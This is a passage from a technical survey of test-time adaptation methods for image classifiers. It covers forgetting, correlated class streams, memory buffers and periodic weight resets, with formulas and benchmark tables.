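L = s(x) H(x) + λ Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

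where θᵢ⁰ is the source value of weight i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance ωᵢ is the average squared gradient of the source model's loss with respect to that weight, an estimate of the Fisher information. If a small change in a weight would strongly affect the loss on ordinary images, ωᵢ is large and moving the weight is expensive. Other weights can adapt freely.

Computing ωᵢ requires images that resemble the source data. The source model's predictions replace labels, and EATA needs the images only once, before adaptation starts. Niu, Wu and colleagues used 2,000 images and found that 300 were enough. They list EATA as using no source data because a user could select suitable images from the deployment stream with a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Maharana and colleagues, however, count the Fisher information as source information, which makes the method source-light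 in the terms used here. The distinction matters if someone downloads a model and first runs it in fog, because the stream may not contain any clear images yet.

When reset after each corruption type, Tent had an average error of 57.4 per cent on ImageNet-C at severity 5, and EATA had 52.2 per cent. EATA did no worse when it ran through all 15 types without a reset, with an error of 52.0 per cent, and its accuracy on clean photographs stayed close to its original level.

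Without EATA's penalty, accuracy on noisy images was about the same, but accuracy on clean ones was much lower. The penalty therefore mainly prevents forgetting, while the filter reduces the errors the model learns from. Niu, Wu and colleagues did not report a run without resets that used only the filter, so it's unclear whether the filter alone would have prevented Tent's collapse. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) extends EATA with terms that keep the adapted model's confidence in line with its accuracy.

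### Whether forgetting is a problem

Before CoTTA, Sun and colleagues, who developed test-time training, had argued instead that forgetting the source is harmless when the source conditions no longer apply, and that a method should perhaps even exploit the forgetting. They thought forgetting past test images was harmless too, because the model has already labelled them and would train again on any that came back.

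That last argument depends on the training signal. Rotation prediction still has correct answers after a model has collapsed, so a returning condition could help the model recover. Tent, however, would learn only from the collapsed model's own predictions.

Some of the same researchers argued for forgetting again, this time using real video. In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reconstruct hidden parts of each frame, using the current frame and the 15 before it, or 1.6 seconds of video. The weights carried over from frame to frame. On three videos of about five minutes each, the score for outlining individual objects rose from 16.7 to 37.6. Resetting the weights after every frame gave 35.4, so some memory helped. Memory of the distant past did harm, since training on all the frames of a video before predicting gave only 33.6, even with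 the best stopping point chosen by test performance.

Wang, Sun and colleagues explain this with a bound on the excess loss from training on the last k frames:

excess loss ≤ (1/2a) (k² b² η² + σ²/k)

Here η limits how much neighbouring frames differ, σ² is the noise in the self-supervised gradient, and a and b describe the shape of the main loss. A longer window averages out more of the noise, which shrinks the second term, but it includes older scenes, which increases the first. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window, k = (σ²/2b²η²)^(1/3). If the scene changes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long. The bound assumes that the self-supervised gradient equals the main task's gradient plus zero-mean noise, which is a strong assumption for an arbitrary auxiliary task.

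These results are more about forgetting old frames than forgetting the source model, and they come from treating each video separately. So they don't show that a car can safely forget clear weather during a week of fog. A follow-up, *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026), uses only three frames at a time and includes a way to decide when to adapt.

Lee and Chang (2024), in *Continual Momentum Filtering on Parameter Space for Online Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that tying a model to frozen source weights limits how far it can adapt. They instead tie it to a set of anchor weights that change during adaptation. After each gradient step, the method updates the anchor with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter takes the adapted weights as the noisy measurement and shifts the anchor towards them. The method also moves the anchor back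 towards the source weights at every step, then mixes the anchor into the adapted model. On ImageNet-C with the corruption types mixed, a ResNet-50 had an error of 67.6 per cent with this method and 69.5 per cent with ROID, which repeatedly mixes in the frozen source weights.

Some systems seem to adapt without forgetting much. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) describes tests in which a walking robot faced increasingly severe shifts, such as extra mass on its calf, and then returned to flat ground without disturbances. Both adaptation methods tested regained normal performance immediately.

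### Separate modules for recurring conditions

A model with a single set of adapted weights overwrites what it learned in fog when it adapts to night, and has to learn it again when the fog returns. An alternative is to store a separate small module for each condition. *Test-time Adaptation in the Dynamic World with Compound Domain Knowledge Management* (2022) already did this, choosing a module according to the domain type of the current image. The idea has become common since 2025.

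Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Class-aware Domain Knowledge Fusion and Fission for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, freeze a vision transformer and train only prompts, small vectors that enter the network along with the image. Their method, KFF, stores each domain prompt with the feature mean and standard deviation of the batches it came from. For a new batch, KFF works as follows:

1. Compute the batch's feature statistics and their distance dᵢ from those of each stored prompt.
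2. Combine the prompts within a set distance, with weights proportional to exp(−dᵢ/τ), where τ is a constant. If none is close enough, create a new prompt.
3. Train the result to bring the batch's feature statistics closer to the source statistics and to lower entropy.
4. Store what was learned, and merge the two most similar prompts if the store is full.

A second store holds class prompts, which different conditions can share. Step 2 has a distance limit because an earlier method, DPCore, applies everything it has stored to every batch, including prompts from conflicting conditions. KFF's error on ImageNet-C was 34.8 per cent, 5.1 points below DPCore's. But each corruption type appeared only once in that test, so the result doesn't measure how well KFF handles a condition that returns.

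*IMSE* (2026) tests this more directly. It splits the images of each ImageNet-C corruption into ten sets of 5,000, so each corruption type returns ten times with new images. A version of the method that retrieves stored modules stayed stable through all the rounds and did better than earlier methods. This test is stricter than CoTTA's driving test, which repeated the same photographs.

Storing modules can take very little memory. PACE, the method in *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), describes each condition with 2,304 numbers (about 0.0088 megabytes). It archives them when it detects a shift and discards the most redundant entries. *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* instead uses a router that mixes the outputs of several small modules.

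Other methods store information about past inputs. *Reshaping the Online Data Buffering and Organizing Mechanism for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) keeps confident target images with their pseudo-labels and trains on them again. Another loss preserves the similarities between classes that the source model learned. In *Not Every Correction Helps*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that past observations can mislead once conditions have changed. Their method, GAIN, uses these observations to correct the source model's predictions, and determines whether and how strongly to apply each correction.

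Freezing the source model prevents it from forgetting, but a module can still learn from wrong predictions, and a method can still pick the wrong module. Many of these methods also need information from the source data. KFF uses about 300 unlabelled source images to compute its reference statistics. Zhu and colleagues object that some methods that freeze the model must first train their added parts on the source data, which isn't possible with an off-the-shelf model.

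## Streams in which neighbouring inputs are alike (from 2022)

In the continual tests on corrupted images, conditions changed, but the images within each corruption type were shuffled, so every batch contained a mixture of classes. Real streams are rarely so well mixed. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, which meets mostly cars on the motorway and more pedestrians and bicycles in town. A motion sensor on someone's body records a fall for a moment and sleep for hours. The class proportions p(y) in such a stream change over time, and researchers call the stream "non-i.i.d." because its inputs are not independent draws from one distribution.

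### What similar inputs do to batch statistics

Suppose a feature averages 10 for dogs and 0 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. In a shuffled batch where one image in ten shows a dog, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² + 1 = 10, so the standard deviation is 3.16. Normalisation changes the average dog's value to (10 − 1)/3.16 = 2.85 and the average non-dog's to −0.32, so later layers can easily separate the two groups.

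In a batch of only dogs, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1. The layer turns the average dog's reading into 0, which is close to the −0.32 that meant "not a dog" in the shuffled batch. It also magnifies the differences between dogs. Readings of 9 and 11 end up 2 apart, compared with 0.63 apart in the shuffled batch.

Batch statistics remove fog in exactly the same way, but fog is irrelevant to the label.

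Similar inputs also contain less information than their number suggests. If n inputs each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

Var = (σ²/n) (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 64 inputs with a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean is (σ²/64) × 32.5 = 0.508 σ². The mean of two independent inputs has a variance of 0.5 σ², so the batch of 64 estimates the mean about as well as two independent inputs would. Adding more inputs with the same correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent inputs can never exceed 1/ρ = 2. Schneider and colleagues needed about eight independent images before batch statistics alone did better than no adaptation.

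In practice, inputs farther apart in the stream are less correlated, so a large enough batch includes other scenes and classes. Gong and colleagues found that most methods recovered with larger batches, but that both prediction and adaptation became slower.

### Simulating a correlated stream

Most image datasets consist of unrelated photographs, so researchers reorder the images to place similar ones together. Gong and colleagues build the stream by filling a series of slots with images and then joining the slots. For each class, they draw proportions that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution and divide the class's images among the slots in those proportions.

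A parameter δ controls how uneven the proportions are. With four slots and a large δ, a class might be split 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, which is close to shuffling. With a small δ, the split might be 0.93, 0, 0.07 and 0, so most of the class arrives together and the rest arrives later. The usual choice is δ = 0.1. ImageNet has too few test images per class for this procedure, so Gong and colleagues sorted its images by class.

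The table gives their error rates in per cent at severity 5, with a ResNet-18. The methods in the last two rows were designed for correlated streams.

| | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3 | 42.3 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Batch statistics | 21.6 | 73.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
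| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 | 71.5 | 97.0 |
| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 70.3 | 80.6 |

Reordering the same images made three otherwise useful methods perform much worse than no adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, batch statistics cause nearly all of the drop in performance, and Tent's gradient steps add only three points. CoTTA's averaged teacher and random restoration do not prevent the drop, because CoTTA also normalises with the current batch.

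The gradient steps also cause a problem, which *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) describes. Lowering entropy moves the boundary between two classes away from the images in the current batch. If several batches in a row contain only one class, the boundary keeps moving in the same direction until it has passed the other class. The model then confidently mislabels images of that other class when they arrive.

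This is hard to notice without labels. Boudiaf and colleagues ran entropy minimisation with three learning rates on a stream grouped by class. The model was collapsing at two of the three rates, but the entropy curves did not clearly show it. Tuning the method on one kind of stream and using it on another could lower accuracy by up to 66 points compared with no adaptation.

### LAME: correcting the outputs

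Boudiaf and colleagues concluded that it is safer to leave the weights alone. Their method, LAME, takes the frozen model's predictions for a batch and adjusts them so that images with similar features get similar labels. If qᵢ is the model's prediction for image i, LAME looks for corrected predictions zᵢ that minimise

L = Σᵢ KL(zᵢ ‖ qᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ zᵢ · zⱼ

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises departures from the model's own prediction. The second rewards agreement between images i and j in proportion to wᵢⱼ, the similarity of their features. LAME repeats the update

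zᵢ(k) ∝ qᵢ(k) exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ(k))

until the predictions stop changing.

For example, suppose the model gives an image a 45 per cent probability of "dog" and a 55 per cent probability of "cat". Two similar images each have w = 0.5 and a 90 per cent probability of "dog". The sums in the exponent are 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", so the first update gives "dog" a weight of 0.45 × e^0.9 = 1.11 and "cat" a weight of 0.55 × e^0.1 = 0.61. The probability of "dog" rises to 65 per cent, which changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog".

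This works if similar images usually belong to the same class, which is much more likely in a correlated batch. In tests with a ResNet-50, LAME raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on three correlated streams. It did not help on shuffled, balanced streams, where accuracy was up to about half a point lower than with no adaptation.

LAME also performed better after a change of model. Boudiaf and colleagues chose each method's settings using one ResNet-50, then applied them to another that had been trained slightly differently. Averaged over seven streams, LAME's accuracy was 57.7 per cent, compared with 53.4 for the unadapted model and 28.5 for Tent.

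Because LAME freezes the weights, it learns nothing from one batch to the next. It also needs reasonable initial predictions. In a later test on correlated CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, the source model's error was 72.3 per cent and LAME's was 73.2.

### NOTE: normalising each input and balancing the memory

Gong and colleagues kept weight updates but removed the dependence on the current batch. Their method, NOTE, has two parts.

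The first is a normalisation layer that starts from the stored source statistics and corrects them separately for each image. It computes each feature's mean over the L positions in the image and compares it with the stored mean. The layer ignores differences of up to four standard errors and shifts the stored mean by any excess. It treats the variance similarly.

In the earlier fog example, the stored mean is 5, the stored standard deviation is 2 and the foggy image has a mean of 3. With 64 positions, the standard error is 2/√64 = 0.25, and the layer tolerates a difference of four standard errors, or 1. The foggy mean is 2 below the stored mean, which exceeds the tolerance by 1, so the layer lowers the mean it uses from 5 to 4. An image with a mean of 4.5 would leave the stored mean unchanged. The layer therefore tends to preserve ordinary variation in image content and partly corrects for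 a strong shift.

The second part is a memory of 64 past images, sorted by predicted class. Once it is full, a new image from a less common class replaces a random image from the most common one. A new image from the most common class can replace only an image of its own class, and the probability that it does so falls as more images of that class arrive. After every 64 inputs, NOTE uses the memory to update the stored statistics and takes one entropy step on γ and β.

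On correlated CIFAR-10-C, the new layer alone lowered the error from 42.3 to 24.6 per cent, the memory alone lowered it to 27.5, and both together lowered it to 21.1. Balancing the classes in the memory made little difference. With a plain random sample of past inputs instead, the error was 20.5 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 21.1 for the balanced memory, and 48.2 per cent on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 47.0.

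NOTE does not quite meet the definition of fully test-time adaptation, because Gong and colleagues put the new layers into the network during training. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned an existing network on clean training images for 30 epochs.

### RoTTA: changing conditions and correlated classes together

NOTE's main tests kept the conditions fixed, and CoTTA's kept the classes shuffled. In *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, Yuan, Xie and Li (2023) combined changing conditions with clustered classes in a setting they call *practical test-time adaptation*. The corruption type changes without a signal, and a Dirichlet distribution with δ = 0.1 clusters the classes within each type.

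Their method, RoTTA, normalises with a running average of statistics, which starts at the source values and moves 5 per cent of the way towards the statistics of a 64-image memory at each update. The memory gives every class an equal share of the space. When two images compete for a place, RoTTA discards the one with the higher score

H = 1/(1 + exp(−A/N)) + U/log C,

where A is the image's age in inputs, N is the memory's capacity, U is the entropy of its prediction and C is the number of classes. With ten classes, a new image with entropy 1.15 scores 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. An image that has been in memory for 64 inputs, with entropy 0.46, scores 0.73 + 0.20 = 0.93 and keeps its place. RoTTA then trains a student on the stored images, with less weight on older ones, and uses a slowly moving teacher for predictions, much as CoTTA does.

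The table gives the error in per cent over all 15 corruption types.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Batch statistics | 75.2 | 52.9 |
| Tent | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| CoTTA | 83.2 | 52.2 |
| LAME | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| NOTE | 31.1 | 73.8 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 35.0 |

NOTE's average error on CIFAR-100-C doesn't show how much the error rose during the stream, from 45.7 per cent on the first corruption type to 98.2 on the last. A balanced memory evidently doesn't stop errors from accumulating if the model keeps minimising entropy. RoTTA had the same problem when Yuan and colleagues replaced its teacher and student with plain entropy minimisation, and its error on CIFAR-100-C rose to 95.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10-C, going back to batch statistics raised RoTTA's error to 75.4 per cent, and training on the stream without the memory raised it to 47.1.

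Correlation between neighbouring inputs still does harm with RoTTA. CoTTA had reached lower errors, 16.2 and 32.5 per cent, on shuffled streams with the same corruptions in a different order, starting from source models with the same initial errors.

The same research group later argued, in *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), that its own setting was too narrow, because a stream dominated by one class at a time is only the extreme case and class proportions can change by any amount. The extended method trains on a balanced memory so that the weights do not favour the currently common classes, then shifts the outputs towards those classes. It therefore benefits from correlation, as LAME does, without building it into the weights.

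### SAR: avoiding batch normalisation

Another option is to use a network without batch normalisation. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined three conditions that make batch statistics unreliable: mixed corruptions, imbalanced classes and batches of one image. Networks with group or layer normalisation were more stable in all three, but Tent could still collapse on them. The size of the gradient rose suddenly just before a collapse and fell to almost zero afterwards.

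Their method, SAR, first skips images whose predictions have high entropy, using the same threshold as EATA, because many of these produce large gradients. Some harmful images pass the filter, so SAR also looks for weights at which a bad step does little damage. It moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours flat regions of the loss, where entropy stays low when the weights change slightly. If the running average of the entropy becomes extremely small, which suggests a collapse, SAR restores the source weights.

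The table gives average accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C at severity 5. In the first column, the images arrive in class order.

| | Class order | 15 types mixed | One image per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation, no adaptation | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Tent | 22.0 | 13.4 | 21.5 |
| EATA | 31.6 | 38.1 | 36.5 |
| SAR | 37.2 | 38.3 | 34.5 |
| Vision transformer, no adaptation | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
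| Tent | 47.3 | 16.5 | 47.7 |
| EATA | 49.9 | 55.7 | 46.6 |
| SAR | 58.0 | 57.1 | 56.3 |

With batch normalisation, Tent's accuracy in the same three tests was 2.1, 2.3 and 0.1 per cent. On the transformer, even plain Tent gained 17 points when images arrived in class order, so entropy minimisation can still work with correlated classes if the model does not use batch statistics.

SAR's averages hide some failures. On the ResNet-50 with images in class order, it did worse than no adaptation on four of the 15 corruption types. Accuracy on snow fell from 40.4 per cent without adaptation to 23.9 per cent with SAR. On the transformer, the filter raised Tent's average by 5.5 points and the search for flat regions added 1.4. Restoring the source weights added another 3.7, almost entirely on snow and frost. The follow-up paper *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) confirms that the filter and the search for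 flat regions together keep gradients in a normal range, except on snow and frost.

Niu and colleagues treat very low entropy as a sign of collapse, whereas Boudiaf and colleagues found that entropy did not reveal collapse. Both can be right, since a model may lose most of its accuracy well before its entropy gets close to zero. In that case, SAR's safeguard would detect collapse only in its late stage.

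### When similarity helps

NOTE and RoTTA are designed to undo the correlation by building something like a shuffled batch from an unshuffled stream. In video experiments by Wang, Sun and colleagues, however, training on the last 1.6 seconds beat training on the whole video, which suggests that the correlation can be useful.

The earlier calculation about 64 correlated inputs helps to explain this. Those inputs are equivalent to two independent images, which is very little for estimating the average over all the scenes a camera might record. But the model only has to handle the next frame, and the last few frames are the best evidence for that. A model that specialises in them doesn't have to work well on other scenes. Wang, Sun and colleagues call this advantage *locality*.

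Their method can focus this narrowly because it trains the model to fill in the hidden 80 per cent of each frame. Predicting the same class for every input would lower entropy but not this reconstruction loss. Most of the benefit came from a single gradient step per frame. Averaging the predictions of neighbouring frames, a much simpler way to use their similarity, made little difference.

The result conflicts with earlier studies, in which more test data gave better results. Wang, Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to those studies' artificial corruptions. If every image has the same noise, each one helps the model learn to ignore that noise, so an image from an hour ago is as useful as the most recent one. In a real video, the difficulty changes with the scene.

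Their evidence does not show that Tent or batch statistics work on such streams, because their method did not rely on either. Like other forms of test-time training, it needs a specially trained model.

### Which inputs to remember

Memories became common in methods for correlated streams, but each paper tested its memory together with its own adaptation method. *GoTTA be Diverse* (Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues, 2026) combined various memories with various adaptation methods. It also proposed GoTTA, a family of memories that balance the classes and avoid near-duplicates within each class. One version, FPS, compares a new image with the most similar stored image of the same predicted class and rejects the new image if the two are too similar.

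The table gives accuracy in per cent on correlated CIFAR-10-C with changing corruptions. The unadapted model scored 56.5.

| Contents of the memory | Batch statistics, 32 images | Batch statistics, 64 images | RoTTA, 32 images | RoTTA, 64 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 24.8 | 24.8 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Most recent inputs | 72.6 | 76.1 | 68.9 | 75.5 |
| Random sample of all past inputs | 50.5 | 64.9 | 40.3 | 57.7 |
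| NOTE's memory | 72.5 | 76.6 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| RoTTA's memory | 71.5 | 75.5 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| GoTTA (FPS) | 76.1 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 75.5 |

With room for 32 images, avoiding duplicates was worth about four points. With 64, the advantage disappeared.

The simplest memory, which holds only the most recent inputs, did about as well as the balanced ones. This is odd because the most recent inputs in a correlated stream are themselves correlated. Much of the gain over having no memory probably comes from how the method uses the stored images, for instance by smoothing its statistics over time, and less from which images it stores.

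The random sample had worked well for Gong and colleagues but did badly here, probably because the conditions now change and a random sample of the whole past keeps images from corruptions that have ended. *BP-TTA* (2026) similarly objects that RoTTA's memory can lag behind when conditions change often, because every training batch consists of stored images. *BP-TTA* instead starts from the current batch, removes redundant images of common classes and adds stored images of rare ones.

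Adding a memory did not help every method. Tent, EATA, SAR and CoTTA stayed below 25 per cent with each of the 32-image memories, far behind the unadapted model.

GoTTA also measures diversity rather coarsely. In its standard form, it compares two images by their predicted class probabilities, so two very different pictures that the model confidently labels "dog" count as near-duplicates. On ImageNet-C, where the memory has 64 places for 1,000 classes, GoTTA's best version with RoTTA reached 38.65 per cent, the same as RoTTA's original memory.

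### How faithful the simulation is

Gong and colleagues checked their simulation against three recorded streams. KITTI is driving video, to which they added artificial rain. HARTH contains movement data from sensors on people's bodies, and ExtraSensory contains smartphone data from people's daily lives. The table gives the error in per cent.

| | KITTI | HARTH | ExtraSensory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 12.3 | 62.6 | 50.2 |
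| Batch statistics | 35.4 | 68.6 | 56.0 |
| Tent | 39.6 | 64.1 | 56.0 |
| LAME | 11.3 | 61.0 | 50.7 |
| NOTE | 10.9 | 51.0 | 45.4 |

Batch statistics and Tent made results worse on all three streams, which confirmed the main danger seen in simulation. The simulation was a poorer guide to the size of the benefits. NOTE halved the error on simulated CIFAR-10-C streams but gained only 1.4 points on KITTI, where its error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.6. LAME gained about 15 points on a simulated stream of ImageNetV2 photographs, but its average gain over three correlated streams, including that one, was 6.7. It must therefore have gained an average of only about 2.5 points on the other two, which were real video.

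One reason may be that the Dirichlet procedure clusters images only by class. Ten consecutive dog images still show different dogs in different places, while ten consecutive video frames show the same dog against the same background. The simulated stream therefore has correlated labels but much more variety within each class than video. A memory that avoids near-duplicates has few to exclude in such a stream, and Alhuwaider and colleagues had to copy every image four times to show the effect clearly.

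The procedure also gives each input a single class, whereas a street scene contains many objects. Even for KITTI, Gong and colleagues cropped each frame to its largest object. The simulation also chooses classes independently of conditions such as weather. Li and colleagues note that the mix of objects around a car waiting at a traffic light differs from that around a moving car in the same weather, so classes and conditions can change separately. But both change together when a car drives from a town onto a foggy motorway, and a memory balanced by class may then fill its pedestrian slots with clear-weather images.

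Rankings from the simulation do not transfer reliably to video either. Alhuwaider and colleagues also tested RoTTA on 1,024 short video clips with added noise. Its accuracy was 0.6 per cent with NOTE's memory, 24.2 per cent with its own and 34.2 per cent with FPS, although NOTE's memory and RoTTA's own had been within half a point of each other on CIFAR-10-C with 32 images. When NOTE was the adaptation method, accuracy was 18.1 per cent with its own memory and 0.1 per cent with FPS. The comparison does not include the unadapted model's accuracy on these clips, so even the best of these combinations may be worse than not adapting the model.

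## Long deployments and when to reset the weights (from 2023)

In 2023, the usual large-scale test of continual adaptation chained together all 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C at severity 5, for a total of 750,000 images. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces that many in about seven hours. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran methods on streams ten times as long. Of the seven weight-updating methods they took from earlier work, only EATA stayed more accurate than the unadapted model at every level of difficulty. On a vision transformer, EATA also became less accurate than the unadapted model.

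Press and colleagues call a model "collapsed" as soon as its accuracy drops below the unadapted model's. This is broader than the usual meaning, since such a model may still predict many different classes.

### A stream of constant difficulty

The chained test had two other weaknesses besides its length. Its corruption types differed greatly in difficulty, so accuracy could drop simply because a harder type had begun. It also always switched between types abruptly, whereas some real changes, such as nightfall, are gradual.

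Press and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark, *Continuously Changing Corruptions* (CCC). Every image receives two types of corruption, each with a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. To move from motion blur to Gaussian noise, for example, the stream lowers the blur or raises the noise one step at a time until the blur is gone. It then moves from the noise to the next type in the same way.

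There are many routes from one corruption type to the other, and CCC takes one that keeps the difficulty nearly constant. To find these routes, Press and colleagues ran an unadapted ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every combination of types and severities, a total of 463 million corrupted images. The routes keep this network's accuracy near 34 per cent (CCC-Easy), 17 per cent (CCC-Medium) or 2 per cent (CCC-Hard). Each level has nine runs of 7.5 million images, one for each combination of three corruption orders and three speeds of change. Because the unadapted model's accuracy stays roughly flat, a lasting decline in an adapted model's accuracy suggests that the changes to its weights are responsible. The images come from only 50,000 photographs, so each appears about 150 times in a run, with different crops, flips and corruptions.

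The table gives accuracy in per cent with a ResNet-50. ETA is EATA without the penalty on changing important weights.

| | Chain of 15 types | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

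The ETA results show that filtering out uncertain predictions is not enough to prevent collapse, which the original EATA experiments had left open. ETA's accuracy dropped to 1.1 per cent on CCC-Medium. On the chain, it had looked stable and even beaten EATA, so EATA's penalty seemed to reduce accuracy. CoTTA also beat the unadapted model on the chain but did worse than it at all three levels of CCC.

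Length does not ruin every model, however. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent had not collapsed even after 100 million images.

EATA's stability is less certain than the table suggests. Press and colleagues computed its importance weights from the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream, whereas the original code used clean photographs. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* reran EATA on CCC-Hard and got a score of 0.8 per cent instead of 8.7.

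### Resetting at fixed intervals

RDumb, the best method in the table, runs ETA and restores the source weights every 1,000 steps, without detecting whether a reset is needed. With 64 images per step, that is once every 64,000 images, or 117 times in a full run.

This works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On corruption types outside the main test, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Resetting every 1,000 steps therefore leaves most of each interval for using what the model has learned. On a stream made from those types, accuracy was 42.1 per cent with resets every 125 steps, 46.7 per cent with resets every 1,000 and 46.4 per cent with resets every 2,000, so resetting somewhat too late reduced accuracy only slightly.

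Press and colleagues also built a small model that shows how entropy minimisation can help at first and do harm later. Two classes differ along one direction, and the shift adds noise almost at right angles to it. A normalisation layer feeds a linear classifier, and adaptation changes only the layer's scales. Lowering entropy pushes inputs away from the boundary between the classes. At first, the scales move towards values that separate the classes well. But strong noise also spreads the inputs out, so the scales move past those values until the classifier confidently sorts inputs by their noise. With weaker noise, accuracy stays high.

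In this model the adapted weights keep growing, and Press and colleagues found the same growth in a real network. The growth there became visible only well after accuracy had collapsed, so the size of the weights does not work as an early warning.

RDumb is no guarantee either. With a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, it scored 8.0 per cent, compared with 9.3 for no adaptation.

### How errors build up when conditions return

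The lighting in a surveillance camera's view changes in much the same way every day. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) imitated this by taking Yuan and colleagues' setting, with changing corruptions and clustered classes, and repeating the whole stream 20 times. The error of RoTTA, the method designed for that setting, rose on CIFAR-10-C from 24.6 per cent on the first pass to 70.3 per cent on the twentieth, compared with 43.5 per cent for the unadapted model.

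Hoang and colleagues explain the decline by analysing a simple classifier. It sorts numbers into two equally common classes, with true means μ₀ = 0 and μ₁ = 2, and keeps an estimate of each mean. After labelling some inputs, it moves each class's estimate slightly towards the inputs it assigned to that class.

Let ε be the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. These inputs drag the estimate for class 0 towards class 1. If d is the distance from that estimate to μ₁, α the update rate and p₀ the proportion of class 0, then

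dₜ − dₜ₋₁ ≤ α p₀ (|μ₀ − μ₁| − dₜ₋₁/(1 − εₜ))

The distance must shrink whenever ε > 1 − d/|μ₀ − μ₁|. At the start d = 2, so any error moves the estimate. If ε stays at 0.1, the movement stops at d = 1.8, with the estimate at 0.2. But the boundary between the classes lies halfway between the two estimates, so it has shifted from 1 to 1.1, and more inputs from class 1 now get the label 0. This raises ε, and the estimate can move again. If the process runs to its end, class 0 receives every input and has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2 (each true class has a variance of 1).

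Hoang and colleagues had to introduce errors into their simulation by flipping 10 per cent of the correct class-1 labels at every step. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate, so their analysis explains how mistakes spread but not where they come from. The analysis also predicts that similar classes merge first. The collapsed RoTTA model fits this prediction, since it labelled almost every animal "deer" and used "airplane" for vehicles.

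Their own method, PeTTA, adapts more cautiously as the model drifts. For each class it compares the recent mean of the features, μₜ, with their mean on source images, μₛ:

γ = 1 − exp(−(μₜ − μₛ)ᵀ Σₛ⁻¹ (μₜ − μₛ))

Σₛ contains the variances of the source features. The value of γ is 0 without drift and approaches 1 as drift becomes severe. PeTTA averages γ over the classes it has just predicted, strengthens the pull towards the source weights in proportion to γ, and multiplies its teacher's update rate by 1 − γ, so the teacher changes more slowly as drift increases. Another loss keeps the predictions close to the source model's. PeTTA is source-light because it uses source statistics.

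PeTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 24.3 per cent on the first visit to 23.0 on the twentieth, and its error on ImageNet-C fell from 65.3 to 60.2. Adjusting the strength of the pull matters, since a pull of constant strength left the average error on CIFAR-10-C at 42.0 per cent, compared with 42.6 without any pull.

Hoang and colleagues also tested resets, using RoTTA as the underlying method. The table gives the average error over 20 visits in per cent.

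| RoTTA's weights reset | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 images | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| At each change of corruption (10,000 images) | 26.0 | 43.6 |
| After each full cycle (150,000 images) | 24.8 | 35.4 |
| Never | 51.3 | 61.4 |
| PeTTA, never reset | 22.8 | 35.1 |

Every reset schedule prevented the long decline, but the best one requires knowing the length of the cycle. On CIFAR-100-C, resetting at the true boundaries did worst of the three, so the point where conditions change is evidently not necessarily the right time to reset.

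The first row is Hoang and colleagues' version of RDumb, which resets RoTTA after 1,000 images, whereas Press and colleagues' original resets ETA after 1,000 batches. The difference matters for Hoang and colleagues' comparison on CCC, where PeTTA had an error of 64 per cent and their version of RDumb had 75 per cent. The unadapted model's error of 83 per cent in that comparison matches CCC-Medium, where the original RDumb had an error of 61.1 per cent.

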